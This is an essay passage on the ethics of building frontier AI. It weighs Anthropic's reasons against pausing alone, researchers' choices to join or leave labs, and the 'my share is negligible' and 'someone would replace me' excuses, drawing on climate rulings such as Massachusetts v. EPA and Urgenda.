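Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, argues against promising to pause alone. He thinks some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. He expects a long period in which a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous, so a pause would look like a false alarm. He also thinks the old commitments distorted the company's judgement. Staff knew that development would stop if they found a model too dangerous, and he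 felt enormous pressure to find otherwise, although he does not believe the company reached unreasonable conclusions. He accepts that pausing alone could become right in other circumstances.

This last argument is strong, and it comes from someone who saw the pressure firsthand. But it counts against more than pause commitments. People who feel pressure to underrate a model's danger will feel similar pressure to overrate their company's good influence, since both beliefs let the work continue. Some critics add that Karnofsky treats weak regulation as a fact about the political climate when Anthropic could do more to change that climate. He replies that governments should learn that companies will not keep risks low by themselves.

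Critics of starting AI companies to make AI safer point to the history of doing so. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic for similar reasons. Each new company may have improved safety practices, but it also added a competitor. The unilateralist's curse applies too, because among the many groups that consider starting a company, those that overestimate how good their influence would be are the most likely to do it. Defenders can answer that powerful AI was coming anyway and that careful people had to be among those building it, though nobody has observed what would have happened if they had stayed out.

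Individual researchers have reached different conclusions from similar worries. Joe Carlsmith put the chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more, but joined Anthropic in 2025 because he thought he could do more good inside. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, and warned the public instead. They disagreed mostly about how much an insider can change, which depends on the company and the job.

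*The Morality of Substitution Intervention* considers an arms-trade version of the third excuse, that selling weapons to Saudi Arabia lets Britain limit the unjust harm done in Yemen. That could justify a seller who really restrains the buyer. MacAskill's example of Oskar Schindler sets a rather high standard. Schindler deliberately ran his munitions factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

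### "A drop in the ocean" in court

Judges have heard the first two excuses from governments that did not want to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Environmental Protection Agency argued that Massachusetts could not sue it for refusing to regulate emissions from new cars. It said that American cars contributed too little to rising seas and that growing emissions in China and India would outweigh any reduction. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, reasoning that American transport produced about 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide and that a cut would slow the global increase whatever other countries did. The majority added that governments usually deal with huge problems in small steps. Chief Justice Roberts replied in dissent that new cars accounted for only a fraction of that small share.

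The Dutch government could more plausibly call its share negligible, at about 0.5 percent of world emissions. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court still upheld an order to cut Dutch emissions by at least 25 percent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It reasoned that every country has to do its part, because otherwise each could escape responsibility by pointing to the others. It also held that no reduction is negligible when the world has a limited amount left to emit. This reasoning resembles asking "what if everyone did this?", except that the countries had already accepted a common goal by treaty.

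The second excuse has been more successful. In 2024 a Dutch appeal court accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but refused to order a fixed percentage cut. The judges noted that Shell could meet such a cut for the fuel its customers burn by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, which other companies would then sell instead. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that vehicle emissions endanger the public, arguing among other things that ending all of them would make no material difference to the climate by 2100.

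A developer that contributed a fifth of the total AI risk would struggle to call its share negligible under the reasoning in either *Massachusetts* or *Urgenda*. It would have a stronger defense if it could prove that competitors would replace whatever it gave up. Both rulings also concerned governments with legal duties to protect people, so they are of little help in judging an individual employee.

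### What a company, an executive and a junior researcher owe

The second excuse is an argument against restraint by one company alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes between a company's own decisions to put safety before speed and processes across the field to prevent a race to the bottom. Competitors can undo one company's restraint by carrying on, but they can't do this if a joint limit binds them all. A company that says it would slow down if the others did should therefore publicly promise to accept such a limit if they do too. If they refuse, it has given up little by promising. If the company opposes a workable law that would bind them all, its excuse is much weaker.

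Anthropic has expressed some support of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, wants the world to keep open the option of slowing or pausing development. In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to require testing, outside evaluation and disclosure from frontier developers. These duties would bind its competitors too, but they would not cap the total risk. Axios reported in August that the company was not slowing development broadly.

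The first two excuses are weakest for senior decision-makers. In the example, an executive who can stop a release controls 800,000 expected deaths, and a successor might well decide differently. Executives also see evidence that outsiders don't, and often own shares whose value depends on how they judge the claim that taking part lowers the risk, so they should let someone without shares check it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not, and he wants it to request one next time.

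A junior researcher controls much less, is easier to replace and may not know what the company will do with the work. These facts weaken the duty to refuse the job, but the researcher still has a duty to find out what the work is for. Being replaceable is a poor excuse for particular acts such as hiding a bad test result, because a colleague might have reported it. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. A researcher who stays to do good from the inside should decide in advance what would count as failing, and leave if that happens.

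Junior staff can also support a joint limit in public, and they can act together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, and he returned within days. They were not trying to limit risk, but OpenAI could not replace them all, even though it could have replaced almost any one of them.
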